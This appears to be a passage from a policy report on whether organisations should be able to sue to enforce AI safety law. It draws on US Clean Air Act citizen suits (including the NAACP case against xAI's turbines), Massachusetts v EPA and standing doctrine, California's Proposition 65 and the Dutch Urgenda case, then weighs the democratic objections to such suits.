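Most of the rights described so far are meant to make a regulator act, but the citizen suit that the US Congress created in the Clean Air Act in 1970 mainly lets private claimants enforce the law themselves. The right comes from section 7604 of title 42 of the US Code (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). That section allows any person to sue a company that violates an emission standard or builds a major plant without the required permit. A separate part allows suits against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for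 failing to perform a duty that leaves it no discretion.

In a citizen suit, the claimant usually begins by sending the company a notice letter, as ArentFox Schiff's *Two Reasons Why Environmental Citizen Suits Pose Increasing Risk to Businesses* describes, and for most violations must then wait 60 days before suing. The government can block the case by properly pursuing the violation. If the claimant wins, the judge can order the company to comply, pay a fine to the Treasury and cover the claimant's legal fees. Citizen suits have led to more than 2,000 cases in five decades, according to the Sabin Center's *The End of Citizen Suits for Environmental Protection?*.

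In one of them, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the AI company xAI in April 2026 over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its Colossus 2 data centre. The complaint alleges that xAI installed at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, without air permits. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) puts the number of turbines at 69. The state regulator had told xAI that it needed no permits because the turbines were on trailers and temporary.

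In June the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it. The department argued that the data centre was vital to national security and that only the federal government could decide whether to enforce federal law. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the act. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that she did not consider the security concerns relevant. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own motion, including its arguments that the NAACP lacked standing and that citizen suits are unconstitutional (The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

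The case shows why the method would suit AI. The regulator had said that no permit was necessary, and the federal government opposed enforcement, but a court will still examine the turbines. An organisation with a similar right over frontier models could sue the developer directly, without having to prove that an agency had misused its discretion. Congress would first have to write rules precise enough to enforce this way, such as a ban on connecting agents to the internet during hacking tests.

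The right may not last, however. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) says the two rulings have set up an appeal. Phillis (2026), in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*, counted four federal cases in August in which companies or their allies were challenging citizen suits. The challengers argue that the Constitution gives the president control over whether and how federal law is enforced. David Adelman, a law professor in Texas, told Phillis that he would once have put their chances close to zero but now finds a win "not implausible".

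### Massachusetts v EPA and the need for an injury

American law can also force a regulator to reconsider a refusal to make rules. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for pollutants that, in its judgment, endanger public health or welfare. The EPA refused in 2003, saying it lacked the power to regulate these gases and that doing so would be unwise even if it had the power.

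In *Massachusetts v EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that the EPA could not decline to regulate them for policy reasons the act did not mention. The agency had to decide whether the gases endangered the public, or explain on grounds found in the act why it could not. In 2009 it found that they did, and it then set emissions standards for cars. The Trump administration revoked the finding in February 2026.

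A statute could use the word "shall" to oblige an AI regulator to set standards for any kind of model that it judges dangerous to the public. An organisation could then petition for standards, and the regulator could not refuse merely because it preferred voluntary commitments. The 2007 ruling in *Massachusetts v EPA* gives much less help against a failure to enforce, because the US Supreme Court had held in *Heckler v Chaney* in 1985 that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to act against a particular violation.

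The claimants also needed standing. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the Supreme Court takes this to require a concrete, actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. Massachusetts qualified because it was losing coastline to rising seas. The court also gave it "special solicitude" as a state, so a private organisation could not be sure of the same result.

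Congress cannot remove the injury requirement by writing "any person may sue". The statute in *Lujan v Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) used almost those words, but the Supreme Court still required the organisation to show injury. Its members said that American-funded projects abroad threatened endangered animals they hoped to see again some day, and the court found their plans too vague. In 2009 the court refused to infer from the size of an organisation's membership that some member would probably be harmed.

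That last rule is particularly hard to satisfy in AI cases. An association might show that a careless testing policy gives each of its 700,000 members a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmed by a cyberattack, so that about 70 of them will be harmed. It would probably still be denied standing because it couldn't identify which 70.

A drafter could reduce the standing problem by giving the public a right to specific information. In *FEC v Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court accepted that voters had suffered an injury when they could not obtain information that a statute required a political organisation to disclose. If an AI statute required developers to publish their safety tests, someone who needed a missing report for a specific purpose might have standing to demand it. Later rulings have made such claims harder, and a successful claim would only secure the report's disclosure, without requiring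 the developer to make the model safer.

State courts offer a simpler solution because Article III does not bind them. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law on toxic chemicals, already allows private claimants to sue in the public interest over missing warnings without having been harmed themselves. Several of the leading developers are based in California, so a similar provision in the state's frontier AI act would reach them directly, though Congress could override it. Proposition 65 also lets successful claimants keep a quarter of the penalties, which has attracted lawyers who sue mainly to win settlements. An AI version should let successful claimants recover only their reasonable costs.

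### The Dutch public-interest action

In the Netherlands, organisations can challenge government inaction in court without a special statute. Article 3:305a of the Civil Code lets a foundation or association sue to protect the similar interests of other people, if its articles of association cover those interests. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, used it to argue that the state was doing too little about climate change.

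In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It based the state's duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Urgenda, the foundation that brought the case, could invoke those rights on behalf of the country's residents even though it would not have qualified as a victim before the European Court of Human Rights. The Supreme Court left the choice of measures to the government, and so avoided ordering parliament to pass a particular law.

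Dutch lawmakers have since tightened the rules. A law in force since January 2020, which covers events after mid-November 2016, requires an organisation to be sufficiently representative, to have proper supervision of its board, to have enough money and expertise for the case, and to show that the claim is closely enough connected with the Netherlands. Judges may relax some of these conditions if the claim has an idealistic purpose and involves little money. In 2023 the lower house asked the government for stricter rules on how representative organisations bringing such claims must be.

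Campaign groups can still meet the new conditions and bring cases. Greenpeace did so on behalf of the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and in January 2026 a court in The Hague found that the state had not done enough to protect them from climate change.

An AI safety foundation could probably meet the conditions as well, and its claim against the Dutch state would clearly be connected with the Netherlands. It would be harder to win on the substance. In *Urgenda*, the judges took the 25% emissions cut from a range that climate scientists had published and governments had repeatedly acknowledged. AI has no such range, which would also be a problem for an applicant in Strasbourg. Even if the foundation won, the ruling would affect American developers only through the conditions that Dutch and EU law let the government place on their products.

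### Which to try first

The waiting times below are rough estimates based on how long comparable instruments took.

| Instrument | Whom it would bind | Likely wait | Who would enforce it | Reach over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New access-to-justice treaty on AI | States that ratify it | Five years or more | National courts and a treaty committee | Weak unless the US or China joins |
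| Protocol to the Framework Convention | States that ratify it | Five years or more | National courts and a new committee | Weak; the US has only signed the parent treaty |
| Clause in an AI safety treaty | Parties to that treaty | Unknown | National courts, if the clause survives | Strong if the US and China accept it |
| Amendment to Aarhus | Parties that ratify it | Possibly decades | National courts and the Compliance Committee | Weak; the US and China are outside |
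| EU review procedure | The Commission | One to three years | The EU courts | Any developer that sells in the EU |
| US federal citizen suit | Developers and federal agencies | Depends on Congress | Federal courts | Direct, but claimants must show an injury |
| California citizen suit | Developers within the state's jurisdiction | One to three years | State courts | Direct, unless Congress overrides it |
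| Dutch public-interest action | The Dutch state and some companies | None | Dutch courts | Mostly through rules on imported models |

The EU procedure and a Californian statute are the best places to start because they would affect the companies soonest. They also complement each other, since the EU has a strong regulator and the developers are based in California.

A treaty on who may sue makes more sense later. Governments agreed on Aarhus and Escazú after many of them had already let organisations sue at home, so they knew roughly what they were accepting. A few years of AI lawsuits under EU or California law would show other governments whether their fears about such suits were justified. A serious accident could happen in the meantime, so governments should not delay a treaty on AI safety itself until they agree on who may sue.

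### Should organisations have this power at all?

Opponents have a good argument based on democratic accountability. AI policy involves trade-offs among safety, medical progress, economic growth and military strength. Elected politicians can weigh all of these, and can lose their seats if they choose badly. An organisation that exists to prevent cyberattacks has no reason to consider how a delay would harm cancer patients. Sean Radomski, a lawyer who is challenging citizen suits, told Phillis that it is better for the government to hold this power because it "remains accountable to the people". His client, a town in Tennessee, was facing the 31st Clean Water Act suit that one environmental group had filed since 2010.

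The objection is stronger when some groups can afford more litigation than others. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors, and a wealthy foundation wins three cases that occupy 15 of them. The foundation has then set most of the regulator's priorities, and a poorer group with a more urgent complaint must compete for the remaining five. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025), published by the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, also warns that private lawsuits would enrich lawyers at the expense of developers and start-ups, often on behalf of people who had suffered no harm. It adds that fraudulent or deceptive uses of AI are already illegal and that state officials have the tools to deal with them.

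Private enforcement can damage the cause it is meant to serve. Mance (2023) argues this about the environment in *How Private Enforcement Exacerbates Climate Change*. Something similar could happen with AI if organisations used a safety law to delay a model that helps hospitals defend their networks.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a rival scheme that would reduce litigation. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. This would give companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny, but somebody would still have to check the certifiers, whose income might depend on the developers. The scheme is compatible with a right to sue, because organisations could be allowed to challenge a certificate that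 broke the scheme's rules.

A statutory right answers the democratic objection because it enforces what elected politicians have already decided. If parliament orders a regulator to investigate break-ins and the regulator does not, an association that sues is defending parliament's choice, and parliament can repeal the duty if it dislikes the result. Richard Lazarus, an environmental lawyer at Harvard, says that Congress created citizen suits because it knew that agencies lack resources and that some cases are politically awkward. Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court* reports that in 2025 the federal government brought only 21 civil environmental enforcement cases to court, less than a third of the number in the same period of 2024. Earthjustice has a stake in the question because it represents the NAACP against xAI, but its explanation of why outsiders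 are needed matches Lazarus's.

This reply is much weaker for claims like Urgenda's, in which judges use human rights to find that an elected government has set its targets too low. Such rulings may sometimes be justified, but they override a political choice. A legislature that takes the democratic objection seriously should therefore create a right to enforce its AI statute and leave challenges to the statute's adequacy to existing human rights law.

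Goldberg and Hansen's concern about lawyers applies mostly to lawsuits for money. An organisation using the draft clause could win an order to investigate but no damages, so a lawyer seeking a quick settlement would have little to gain. The objection about wealthy groups is harder to answer. Cost caps help small organisations to sue but do not stop large ones from suing more, and donors will always influence which laws get enforced. However, companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can already challenge any rule they dislike. A judge could limit the distortion by letting the regulator show that it needed its inspectors for a more dangerous case first, and by giving it more time to comply.
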